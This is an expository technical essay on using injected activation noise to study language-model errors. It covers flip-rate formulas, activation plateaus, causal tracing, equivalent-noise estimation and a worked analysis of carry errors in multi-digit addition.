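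### The choices behind a noise test

A researcher who injects noise has to choose:

- the site, such as the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), the residual stream, or the output of a head or MLP layer
- the layer, or several layers at once
- the token positions
- the size of the noise, usually the standard deviation σ of the number added to each coordinate
- the covariance, which determines whether all directions get equally strong noise (isotropic noise) or get more where activations naturally vary more
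- the number of random draws per input
- whether to scale σ to the natural variation of activations at the site

The same σ can affect different models very differently. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, added noise to the attention and MLP outputs of eight open models and measured a usable range of σ for each. Below this range, a model could not identify which of two sentences the noise affected, and above it, the model began to fail easy comprehension questions. The range was 0.001 to 0.004 for Mistral-Small-24B and 0.14 to 0.27 for Seed-OSS-36B, so σ = 0.05 would be more than ten times the upper limit for Mistral but below the lower limit for Seed.

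Noise with the same standard deviation can also disturb one part of a model more than another. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of *n* coordinates has a length of about σ√n. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 hidden activations and the residual stream has 768 dimensions, so the same σ produces a noise vector twice as long in the MLP. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that activations from natural text generally grow longer from layer to layer. Transformers rescale the stream before each layer processes it, so the noise's length relative to the activation's matters more than its absolute length. Noise of length 10 is 20% of an activation of length 50 but 2% of one of length 500.

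Dividing σ by the natural spread at each site removes these differences in units, but not differences in how strongly the answer depends on each site.

### How often noise changes an answer

Take a choice between two answers with margin *m*, and add a noise vector ε to the activation *h* at some site. If the noise is small, the margin changes approximately linearly:

m(h + ε) ≈ m + ∇m · ε

Here ∇m is the gradient, which lists how fast the margin changes with each coordinate of *h*. If the coordinates of ε are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then ∇m · ε is also normally distributed. Its mean is zero and its variance is σ² times the sum of the squared entries of the gradient, so its standard deviation is σg, where *g* is the gradient's length. A correct answer flips if the change is below −m, which has the probability

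P(flip) = Φ(−m/(σg))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The noise corrects an error with probability Φ(−|m|/(σg)). This is the error curve from the previous section, with the margin in place of the distance and σg in place of the internal spread.

| Size of the margin | σg = 0.5 | σg = 1 | σg = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 34% | 42% | 46% |
| 1 | 2% | 16% | 31% |
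| 2 | 0.003% | 2% | 16% |

With σg = 1, noise flips a correct answer with a margin of 0.2 in 42% of draws, and it corrects an error with a margin of −0.2 equally often. It flips a correct answer with a margin of 2 in only 2% of draws, but doubling *g* raises that to 16%. The formula has no term for where an error came from, so noise in a component that had no part in the error will correct it as often as noise in the responsible component, provided *g* is the same at both sites.

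Unlike ablation, noise cannot show whether a component favors the right or the wrong answer. In the linear approximation, noise leaves the average margin unchanged, so a head that favors the wrong answer and a head that favors the right one produce the same flip rate if the margin is equally sensitive to both. If noise does shift the average margin, the margin must depend nonlinearly on the activations at the site. To second order, the shift is ½σ² times the sum of the margin's second derivatives at the site.

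A researcher with access to the weights can calculate *m* and *g* without injecting noise, from one run of the model and one gradient computation. As long as the linear approximation holds, the noise experiment provides no further information. It becomes informative when the measured flip rate differs from the predicted one.

Outsiders who can see only a model's answers must work in the opposite direction, estimating its confidence from its flip rate. Pitas and Arbel derive a version of the formula for image classifiers and invert it to do this. The calculation needs *g*, which varies between images, but they could not measure it from labels alone, so they used one constant for all images. This simplification partly explains why pixel noise performed poorly in their tests. When they learned the relation between flip rate and confidence on one image dataset and applied it to another, noise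 gave confidence estimates at least as accurate as those from rotations.

Too few noise draws can make an individual answer's flip rate hard to estimate. If the true rate is 42%, an estimate from ten draws has a standard error of √(0.42 × 0.58/10), or about 16 percentage points. If the true rate is 2%, ten draws will show no flips about 80% of the time. Averaging over a thousand prompts gives a reliable average rate but does not show which individual answers are fragile.

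### Plateaus

The linear approximation assumes that the margin responds to noise at a constant rate, which is often untrue of trained language models. Theoretical work predicts that networks with interference between features need some way to suppress small disturbances. If so, an activation should sit on a plateau, where small changes have little effect on the output.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated an early residual-stream activation in GPT-2 small towards random directions, keeping its length constant, and measured the change in the output probabilities. When they started from an activation produced by real text, the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started from a random activation with a realistic mean and covariance, the output began to change immediately.

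The flip formula can fail when the activation starts on a plateau. Suppose the margin stays at 2 until the noise has moved the activation 3 units in one direction, then drops to −2. The gradient at the starting point is zero, so the formula predicts no flips for any amount of noise. The actual flip rate is Φ(−3/σ), which is 0.1% for σ = 1, 16% for σ = 3 and 31% for σ = 6. Here the flip rate measures the distance to the edge of the plateau, which can't be determined from the margin or the gradient. Noise that reverses a confident correct answer near an edge could therefore leave unchanged an error with a tiny negative margin in the middle of a wide plateau.

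Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, mapped the edges of stable regions by blending activations from two prompts, such as one ending in "the street was very" and one ending in "the street was in". As the blend moved from the first prompt to the second, the output hardly changed, then jumped, then settled again. In untrained models the output changed almost steadily. The jump became sharper with more training and, within two model families, with more parameters. In one example, crossing a single boundary coincided with hundreds or thousands of internal switches changing state, so these regions are much larger than the linear pieces that make up the network's function.

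When the two prompts ended in similar words, such as "mist" and "dust", a small model's output changed almost linearly even after training. The flip formula may therefore work reasonably well for errors near a decision boundary, where the competing inputs are often very similar, and fail for larger changes of meaning. But Janiak and colleagues saw a smaller difference between similar and dissimilar prompts in larger models, so a researcher would have to check whether this holds in the model being studied.

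The plateaus also complicate comparisons between layers. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, found that in GPT-2 Large, plateaus became flatter and their edges sharper with every layer between the intervention and the measurement. Noise can therefore have less effect at layer 2 than at layer 30 even if layer 2 is no less important to the answer, because the network has more layers left in which to suppress the noise. Holding the MLP outputs fixed during the blend removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. The MLP layers were also most sensitive to their input at the plateau edges, so *g* is far from constant along the path.

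Finlayson and colleagues extended this picture to models from 2024 and 2025 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They found that natural activations lie in separate basins, regions where later layers pull nearby activations closer together relative to their surroundings. At many layers, random activations with the same mean and covariance as natural ones shrank, while the natural ones grew. At the layer that best separated the two in each model, ranking activations by growth alone placed a natural one above a random one 97% to nearly 100% of the time. After several more layers, the random activations began to grow at the same rate as natural ones, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as gradual error correction.

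They also have evidence that the basins affect behaviour. To make a model switch from English to Chinese, they moved each activation along a fixed direction, either by a tuned constant distance or to the bottom of the next basin. On text from a new source, the model still chose a non-Chinese token 8.2% of the time with the constant distance and 6.6% with the basin method. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that the effect of a disturbance depends on both its size and the boundary it crosses.

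### Which random directions to compare

An isotropic noise vector points in a random direction, but models are more sensitive to some directions than others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found that sensitivity differed by up to about 70-fold between the least and most responsive directions. If injected noise has little effect, it may therefore have missed the directions the model is most sensitive to.

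The covariance of the noise affects this directly. If Σ is the covariance matrix, the standard deviation of the change in margin is

√(∇mᵀ Σ ∇m)

which equals σg when the noise is isotropic. Suppose activations at a site naturally vary with a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.3 in another. Isotropic noise with the same total variance has a standard deviation of about 2.1 in each. If the margin depends only on the direction with little natural variation, isotropic noise moves it seven times as much as covariance-matched noise. If it depends only on the other direction, isotropic noise moves it about 30% less.

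*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) compared several kinds of perturbation of equal length on about two million tokens. Perturbations in directions drawn from a realistic covariance changed the model's output more than isotropic ones did. This would be expected if GPT-2 depends mostly on directions in which its activations vary, because most of the length of isotropic noise would then lie in directions that matter little.

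The choice of baseline has changed conclusions about sparse-autoencoder errors. Researchers had found that replacing an activation with its sparse-autoencoder reconstruction damaged the output far more than adding isotropic noise of the same length as the reconstruction error, and they called these errors pathological. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed the measurement, but most of the excess damage disappeared when they compared the errors with covariance-matched directions instead. How closely the two matched varied by layer.

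Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in an earlier comparison by Heimersheim and Mendel, who had reported that pushing an activation towards another real activation changes the output sooner than pushing it towards a random one. Heimersheim and Mendel calculated each direction by subtracting the original activation from the target, so every push also removed some of the original, much as a partial ablation does. When Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, the effects became smaller, and real and covariance-matched random directions gave almost the same result.

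Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a stricter test, which asks whether the model is more sensitive to two pure directions than to a mixture of them. They describe the response to a disturbance with components v₁ and v₂ along the two directions as depending on

w₁|v₁|ᵖ + w₂|v₂|ᵖ

The weights w₁ and w₂ allow for different sensitivities to the two directions. If *p* is 2, a mixture has the same effect as a pure direction of the same size, once each direction is measured on its own scale. If *p* is larger, the mixture has to be larger to have the same effect. The average *p* was 2.42 (95% interval 2.29 to 2.62) for directions that represent a concept such as gender or wealth, and 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) for directions made from randomly paired activations. The pattern for concept directions held in six model families.

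The difference is reliable but not large. With p = 2.42 and equal weights, an even mixture of two directions has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p), or about 1.06, times as large as a pure one. If the rule held for noise spread evenly across 768 equally sensitive directions, the factor would be about 1.8, but that extrapolates far beyond the pairs they tested. They also accept that plateaus may reflect general robustness rather than the correction of individual features.

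The result means that isotropic noise poorly imitates a component's own imprecision. An imprecise estimate of a digit sum varies along the directions that represent the sum. Noise of the same length spread across all directions may barely change the activation along those directions, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network tolerates large errors in the estimate.

### Using noise to locate knowledge

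Noise became popular in interpretability as a way of damaging a prompt so that researchers could see which activations repair it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced this method, called causal tracing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It takes three runs:

1. The model completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researcher saves all its activations.
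2. The researcher adds noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which makes the correct answer, "Seattle", less likely.
3. The researcher repeats the noisy run but restores one saved activation. The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" is that activation's indirect effect.

Meng and colleagues added noise with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings, using ten draws per prompt. Noise this strong contributes about 90% of the variance of the altered embedding, so it comes close to an ablation. On 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly without noise, the noise reduced the average probability of the correct token from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring one activation at the subject's last token, in layer 15, raised the probability by an average of 8.7 percentage points. Restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at that token had an effect of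 up to 6.6 points for MLP layers, but only 1.6 for attention layers. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about the subject.

They tested several kinds of noise. Noise of one standard deviation did too little damage for tracing to work, as we might expect if the embeddings lie on plateaus. Uniform noise and covariance-matched noise did enough damage, but had smaller effects than the original noise. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated the analysis with the same settings and found the pattern less stable than they had, with many individual facts not showing it.

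Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with token replacement, which swaps the prompt's subject for a similar one. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in", so the altered prompt is still ordinary text. On 145 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of restoring middle MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. The clear peak near layer 16 almost disappeared with replacement.

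Zhang and Nanda looked for the reason in GPT-2 small, using the task with Mary and John. On ordinary prompts, the name-mover heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Token replacement reversed the roles of the two names but otherwise preserved this pattern. With noise, the heads split their attention almost evenly between the names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the earlier heads that normally direct the name movers gave a score of 1.04 after token replacement but only 0.49 after noise, where 1 is full recovery of the margin. The noise had evidently disrupted more than the information those earlier heads carry. Zhang and Nanda tentatively attribute this to off-distribution states.

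The methods also picked out different heads. When effects were measured by probability, replacement detected three of the four heads that direct the name movers, and noise detected two. Under noise, the measured effect of a first-layer head that normally helps with the task was negative. That head receives the noisy embeddings directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared under noise.

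The peaks may differ in height partly because the two methods measure different amounts of information as well as different amounts of disruption. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum leaves the model with a famous European landmark, so only the information that separates the two buildings has to be restored. Strong noise removes nearly everything about the subject. Zhang and Nanda do not call the results from noise illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak. They recommend replacement where a suitable substitute exists.

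Even a reliable trace would not show where to edit a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing results were a poor guide to which layer to edit. Meng and colleagues had tested their account by changing the weights of one middle MLP layer, and the edited model gave the requested new answer on 99.8% of prompts in a standard test. But an edit can succeed by overriding a fact anywhere on its way to the output, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

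*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which studies how language models evaluate sources, still follows the original recipe, with noise of three standard deviations and ten draws. It divides each recovery by the damage the noise did, and limits extreme values because this ratio becomes unstable when the damage is close to zero.

Causal tracing is also limited as a way to study errors because it starts from an answer the model gets right and identifies activations that restore it. If the model gets the original prompt wrong, restoring its activations can only bring back the error. Tracing the error would show which activations support the wrong answer, but not why the network computed them.

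### Estimating internal noise by adding more

Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical stimuli, developed a more direct use of added noise called the equivalent-noise method. They cannot measure the noise inside an observer, so they add noise to the stimulus and find how much it takes to worsen performance. If performance hardly changes, the internal noise must already have been larger than the added noise.

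It relies on the fact that the variances of independent noise sources add, as *Modelling stochastic resonance in humans* (2017) explains. Applied to a network, with noise of size σ injected at some site, the equation is

total variance = s² + k²σ²

where *s* is the internal noise in the network's estimate and *k* is the factor by which injected noise reaches that estimate. Suppose the network has to decide whether a quantity is above a threshold, and we test it on many inputs exactly 1 unit away. The error rate is Q(1/total spread), so each measured error rate gives a total spread.

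| Added noise σ | Error rate | Total spread | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 24% | 1.41 | 2 |
| 4 | 33% | 2.24 | 5 |

Plotting total variance against σ² gives a straight line with a slope of *k*² = 0.25 and an intercept of *s*² = 1, so *k* is 0.5 and the internal noise *s* is 1. Injecting noise of σ = *s*/*k* = 2 at this site doubles the total variance from 1 to 2, so it adds as much variance as all the network's internal noise.

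In a network, we learn only *k* from the injected noise. The first row of the table already shows that the internal spread is 1, because a researcher who knows the true distance can calculate the spread from the errors made without added noise. The intercept includes imprecision from the whole network, so if we repeated the test at a different site, *k* could change but the intercept would stay at 1, even if that site contributed none of the imprecision.

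The method assumes that *k* is constant, that the internal noise and the decision threshold stay the same when noise is added, and that all errors come from imprecision. In a transformer, plateaus are the most obvious problem. Suppose the network completely suppresses added noise of σ = 2 but not of σ = 4, so the total variance is 1 without added noise, 1 at σ = 2 and 5 at σ = 4. A straight line fitted to all three measurements has an intercept of 0.54, about half the true internal variance. A line through only the two measurements with added noise has an intercept of −0.33, which is impossible for a variance.

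Rescaling also changes *k*. If noise at right angles to an activation is as long as the activation, their sum is √2 times as long, and rescaling the sum to the activation's original length shrinks the signal to 71% of its original size. The next layer receives a weaker signal as well as noise. Self-repair can change the response in a similar way if other components start to compensate only when the noise is strong.

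If a network follows a rule that ignores the relevant quantity on some inputs, such as comparing numbers by their tens digits, the method counts the resulting errors as internal noise even though imprecision didn't cause them. The internal noise of a deterministic network varies only between inputs, so the researcher also needs many different inputs at the same distance from the threshold, not just repeated draws on one input.

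Added noise can also improve performance. It can lift a weak signal over a detection threshold that the signal would not reach alone, an effect called stochastic resonance. *Modelling stochastic resonance in humans* shows that, in a model of human perception with this property, additional internal noise improves detection when there is little external noise and worsens it when there is a lot. The simple fit would be misleading where noise improves detection, because it assumes that any added noise increases errors.

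### Models that recognise the noise

In work first released in April 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues showed that language models can detect injected noise, which all these methods treat only as something that degrades a computation. They gave each of their eight models two sentences, disturbed the activations for one of them with either Gaussian noise or dropout, and asked which sentence had been disturbed. With a strong enough disturbance, all eight models chose the right sentence at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%.

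A model might choose the disturbed sentence whatever the question. To test this, the researchers asked the models easy questions, such as which sentence was about animals, and disturbed one sentence at random. Accuracy stayed above 95% within each model's usable range, so the models were not just choosing the disturbed sentence. For most models, the researchers also ruled out the possibility that the model was picking the less probable sentence.

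Most models could also detect a disturbance when shown a single sentence with nothing to compare it to. When asked whether a disturbance had been applied, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time if there was none, and most answered "yes" at least 95.9% of the time at the highest noise level. Identifying the type of disturbance was much harder. Without examples, only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate as both kinds of disturbance grew stronger.

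This creates a confound for noise tests. Noise in a component makes what it carries less precise, but it also adds a signal that something unusual has happened, which later layers can use. Suppose noise at the digits of an addition problem changes a model's answer. The noise may have moved the estimate of a digit sum across the threshold, or the model may have responded to the disturbance itself, for example by switching to a different way of producing an answer. The flip rate could be the same in both cases.

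This may not happen in every noise test. Fornasiere and colleagues asked the models directly about perturbations, and a model's ability to answer such a question does not show that detection affects its other answers. The high accuracy on easy questions suggests that detection usually doesn't change confident answers. But the margins on those questions were probably large, and even a weak response to the disturbance could matter for errors near a decision boundary, where margins are small.

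A researcher can check for the confound by using noise too weak for the model to locate and seeing whether the effect on errors remains. This check is limited because, according to the flip formula, weak noise changes only the answers closest to the boundary. The researcher can also inject stronger noise at tokens irrelevant to the problem, at a level the model detects equally well. If the same errors disappear, their disappearance cannot be evidence about the component supposed to carry the estimate.

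## A worked case: carrying errors in addition

Addition is a good test case for these methods because a researcher can calculate exactly how close each column comes to producing a carry. People add from right to left on paper, but a language model usually writes its answer from left to right, so it must account for a carry before it writes the answer digit for the column that produces it. In 147 + 255, the first digit of the answer is 4 instead of 3 only because the units column carries into the tens column, which then carries into the hundreds.

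### Which sums go wrong

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested seven models and model setups from 2024 and 2025. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 pairs of random numbers and asked each model for only the sum. On long numbers, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model that could not run code.

They then looked for two kinds of error. In a close-carry error, the first wrong digit from the left is either one too high, when the column to its right adds up to 9, or one too low, when that column adds up to 10. In a misalignment error, the answer starts with at least six digits of the sum produced by shifting one number by up to ten places. Together, the two kinds accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's, 62.9% of GPT-5's and at least 55.6% of every other model's.

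Close-carry errors lie near a decision boundary. Only about 19% of columns in random problems add up to 9 or 10 (counting any carry into the column), so the frequency of such columns does not fully explain why these errors are frequent.

In a misalignment error, a model adds the wrong digits together, so it can handle every carry correctly and still get a completely wrong total. These errors seem to depend partly on tokenisation. GPT-5 splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, and it was more accurate when the number's length was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group at the end. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which also group digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models take in one digit at a time and mostly shifted by one place, but they made more misalignment errors overall, so grouping digits cannot be the main cause.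 Most of the errors made by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were misalignments. A researcher who pooled all of a model's errors to look for an imprecise carry could therefore be studying mostly misalignments.

### Failures along a long number

If a model fails independently at each close carry with the same probability *p*, it solves a problem with *n* close carries with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Bie and colleagues tested this on problems with exactly 15 close carries. They chose *p* for each model to match its overall error rate, then compared the position of the first error with the formula's prediction. The prediction often fit well, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models failed less often than predicted at the last close carry.

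Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, reject the assumption of independent errors for the tasks they studied, which include addition. They propose that a model pays slight attention to irrelevant tokens, and that the resulting errors build up over the text until they cross a threshold. In their account, the largest error during an answer is a vector with *q* components, each normally distributed with a spread proportional to the length *c* of the problem. The answer is right if this vector stays shorter than the threshold. For q = 2, their formula becomes

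accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where rc² is the average squared length of the error vector divided by the square of the threshold. The table compares this with independent failures when both formulas give 90% accuracy on 20-digit numbers.

| Length | Independent failures | Accumulated error, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 99.99% |
| 20 | 90% | 90% |
| 40 | 81% | 44% |
| 80 | 66% | 13% |

If errors accumulate, accuracy stays close to 100% on short problems and then falls quickly. The formula fitted plain addition well for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the prompt made Gemini 2.5 Pro follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, the formula fitted its accuracy too, so Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model otherwise uses different methods for problems of different lengths.

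The two results may be compatible. Bie and colleagues held the number of close carries fixed, while Raju and Netrapalli varied the length. Failures could be independent within a problem even if *p* rises with length. In that case, a single value of *p* would fit one length but not the whole range.

Neither formula explains what happens at a close carry. Errors could be independent from column to column whether the model guesses there or has an imprecise estimate. Accumulated error would probably do the most damage where margins are smallest, which could well be at close carries, but its formula includes only the length, so it can't be used to test this.

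### An imprecise estimate of the carry

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that a model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry. For the digit the model is about to write, the potential is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. The potential for the hundreds digit is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1.

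They call their account noisy quantisation. The network's estimate is Φ + e, where *e* is normally distributed with spread *s*, and the network makes an error when *e* pushes the estimate past a whole number. If *f* is the fractional part of Φ, then

error rate = Q(f/s) + Q((1 − f)/s)

The first term is the chance that the estimated carry is too low, and the second is the chance that it is too high. This applies the general error curve to a quantity with a threshold at every whole number. The error rate is high when Φ is near a whole number and low in between, so its plot against Φ looks like a row of bathtubs.

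Wen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, 10,000 problems that each involved adding three ten-digit numbers. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so no error could result from an earlier one. The formula explained 80% of the variance in error rates, with a fitted spread of about 0.05. For two other models, the spreads were 0.05 and 0.07, and the formula fit somewhat worse. For Qwen3-4B, the spread rose to 0.12 with four numbers and 0.25 with five.

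The fit covers only answers in which a digit was off by one. At the one position with a reported breakdown, 93% of errors were of this kind, so the restriction probably removes few cases. But it removes the cases most likely to contradict the account, since a wrong carry of one always produces an error of one, while a misread column can produce an error of any size. Off-by-one errors can also come from removing information, rather than from an imprecise estimate. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) reports that ablating certain heads in a small addition network sometimes made it add a one where no carry was due.

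The account also doesn't extend to multiplication. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) fitted the same curve to a small Qwen model's error rates on products of two-digit numbers, and it predicted them worse than a flat line would. When the model got the tens digit wrong, its digit was odd or even to match the right one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Being off by one would turn an even digit odd or an odd digit even, so few of these errors can have been off by one.

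### The evidence from the final layer

Wen and colleagues tested whether the network uses a continuous carry by changing its final-layer activations. They chose problems where the column being written adds up to 3 before the carry, so a carry of 1 gives the digit 4 and a carry of 2 gives 5. They then pushed the activations along the direction from the average for correct 4s to the average for correct 5s.

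Wen and colleagues show four examples. Two correct answers, with potentials of 1.62 and 2.36, changed only when the push reached a size of about 0.5. Two wrong answers, with potentials of 2.00 and 1.96, changed at about 0.3 and 0.1. They take the fact that the wrong answers changed under smaller pushes as causal support for their account.

The result would look much the same whatever had caused the errors. After the final layer, only rescaling and one matrix multiplication remain, so a push of size α changes the logit of 5 minus the logit of 4 by about αg, where *g* depends on the direction of the push. The answer changes when αg cancels the original difference, or margin. Answers with small margins therefore change first, whether the margin is small because of an imprecise carry, a guess or a misread digit. A useful control would be a direction from 4s to 5s computed from problems with the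 same carry but different column sums. If pushing along that direction changed the answers in the same order, the experiment would not be evidence of anything specific to carries.

In their other test, Wen and colleagues used one probe to estimate the column's digit sum from the final-layer activation and another to estimate the carry potential, which they rounded down. They added the two to get a corrected digit, then replaced each estimate in turn with the true value.

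| Column sum | Carry | Accuracy | Wrong digits repaired | Right digits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Probe | 86.7% | 42.3% | 93.9% |
| Probe | True value | 96.0% | 69.3% | 99.0% |
| True value | Probe | 90.5% | 65.4% | 94.6% |

They conclude that the carry is the main bottleneck, because supplying the true carry raises accuracy more than supplying the true column sum. But most of that advantage comes from digits the model already had right. Of the digits it had wrong, the true carry corrects 69.3% and the true column sum corrects almost as many, 65.4%.

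With the true carry supplied, the corrected digit is right exactly when the column-sum probe is right, so that probe was right on 99.0% of the digits the model got right but only 69.3% of those it got wrong. By the same reasoning, the carry probe's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 65.4%. Both probes lost about 30 percentage points, although the account assumes that the column sum is usually right even when the digit is wrong. The comparison therefore cannot show that the carry, rather than the column sum, caused the errors. It also doesn't prove that the network had the column sum wrong, because the final-layer activation already favours the wrong digit, and a probe that partly infers the column sum from that digit will be wrong too.

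Evidence from earlier layers would be more informative. Wen and colleagues found that probes suddenly became able to decode the digits at layer 24 of 36, several layers before the final matrix could convert the activations into the right word. The attention outputs also gained carry information in sharper steps than the MLP outputs, which suggests that attention gathers it. These results show only that the information can be decoded. Wen and colleagues did not inject noise or ablate a component before the final layer in either their main experiments or their appendices, so they did not test whether an imprecise estimate in an earlier layer causes the errors.

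### A rule that looks one column ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, explain the same kind of error without any imprecision. They propose that a model looks only one column to the right. If *t* is the sum of the digits in that column, the rule works out two possible carries:

⌊t/10⌋ and ⌊(t + c_max)/10⌋

Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and c_max is the largest carry that could arrive from further right, which is 1 when adding two numbers and 2 when adding three. If the two results agree, the rule uses that carry; otherwise it picks one of the two at random.

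For two numbers, the results differ only when *t* is 9. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so there must be a carry into the hundreds. In 147 + 255, they add up to 9, so the rule's answer is a guess.

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 94.6–98.0% they measured for Mistral-7B (2023) and Gemma-7B (2024). But they treat the 19 possible values of *t* as equally common. With random digits, *t* is 9 one time in ten, more often than any other value, so the rule should be right only 95% of the time. Three of the four measurements are higher than 95%.

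They also built five datasets of 100 two-number sums, each with a different pattern of carries. The table shows the error rates for the hundreds digit. The noise column gives the result of Wen and colleagues' formula for each example sum, with a spread of 0.05.

| Pattern | Example | Potential | Lookahead predicts | Noise predicts | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 0.55 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
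| Units carry only | 236 + 125 | 0.61 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Units carry passes through the tens | 246 + 155 | 1.01 | 50% | 42% | 23% | 19% |
| Tens carry | 252 + 163 | 1.15 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 1% |
| Tens digits add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 0.98 | 50% | 34% | 29% | 14% |

The models fail where the lookahead rule predicts, but the example sums fit both accounts. In both difficult examples, the tens digits add up to 9 and the potential is within 0.02 of a whole number.

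The error rates also show that the models are not following the strict rule. Suppose a model ignores the units digits and carries in a fraction *p* of problems where the tens digits add up to 9. It will be wrong in a fraction *p* of the problems with no carry and 1 − *p* of those with one, so the two error rates must add up to 100%, whatever *p* is. They add up to 52% for Mistral and 33% for Gemma. Unless the two datasets differ in some other relevant way, both models must be using information from the units column.

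Baeumel and colleagues inferred the opposite from probes, which identified the units digit less than 24% of the time while the models were writing the hundreds digit. But a model can roughly estimate whether the units column carries without computing the exact units digit of the answer, so a probe for the exact digit could miss information that the model uses.

A weaker version of the limited-lookahead explanation is still plausible. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) describes a small network, trained only on addition, that could handle a carry passing through one column that sums to 9 but not through several in a row. Llama-3-8B, which writes three digits at a time, made no errors on the two difficult datasets. But when Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit numbers, its accuracy on the last digit of the first three-digit group dropped sharply if the carry came from two columns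 further right.

### Why the bathtub curve does not settle the question

The lookahead rule also produces errors near whole-number potentials. When a model adds three long numbers, the rule doesn't determine the carry if the column to the right adds up to 8, 9, 18 or 19, so the carry has to be guessed. The table shows the resulting error rates, calculated for random digits at each potential, beside the error rates from noise with a spread of 0.05.

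| Potential | Lookahead | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% | 0.003% |
| 0.85 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 28% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 45% | 16% |
| 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.05 | 43% | 16% |
| 1.10 | 23% | 2% |
| 1.15 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1.20 | 0% | 0.003% |

Both curves peak at 1 and fall on either side, so the shape that Wen and colleagues found is not specific to noise. The width is more informative, because a strict lookahead rule would give a wider curve than the one they fitted for Qwen3-4B. This is evidence against the strict rule for this model, but a rule that sometimes looked two columns ahead would give a narrower curve.

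The increase in fitted spread from 0.05 to 0.25 does not favour noise either, because the lookahead rule also predicts a wider bathtub when there are more numbers to add. Under that rule, the number of column sums that force a guess rises from four with three numbers to nine with four and sixteen with five, and these sums lie further and further from the boundary.

### Four sums that separate the accounts

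A researcher can tell the accounts apart by looking at the columns individually instead of combining them into a potential. For the hundreds digit of a sum of two numbers, the potential is t/10 + u/100, where *t* is the sum of the tens digits and *u* is the sum of the units digits. Errors depend only on the potential under the noise account, but only on *t* under the lookahead account.

| *t*, *u* | Example | Potential | True carry | Error rate, noise of 0.05 | Error rate, lookahead |
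|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 0 | 340 + 250 | 0.90 | 0 | 2% | 50% |
| 9, 12 | 147 + 255 | 1.02 | 1 | 34% | 50% |
| 10, 0 | 240 + 160 | 1.00 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 8, 18 | 139 + 259 | 0.98 | 0 | 34% | 0% |

For 340 + 250, the potential is 0.10, or two spreads, below the threshold, so noise produces an error with probability Q(2), about 2%. Lookahead has to guess whether to carry because the tens digits add up to 9. For 240 + 160, the potential is exactly on the threshold, so noise often produces an error, but lookahead doesn't have to guess because the tens digits alone guarantee a carry.

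The spread of 0.05 comes from a different model adding three numbers, so the exact percentages for the noise explanation are only illustrative. But with any spread, the noise explanation predicts more errors on 240 + 160 than on 340 + 250, and the lookahead explanation predicts the opposite.

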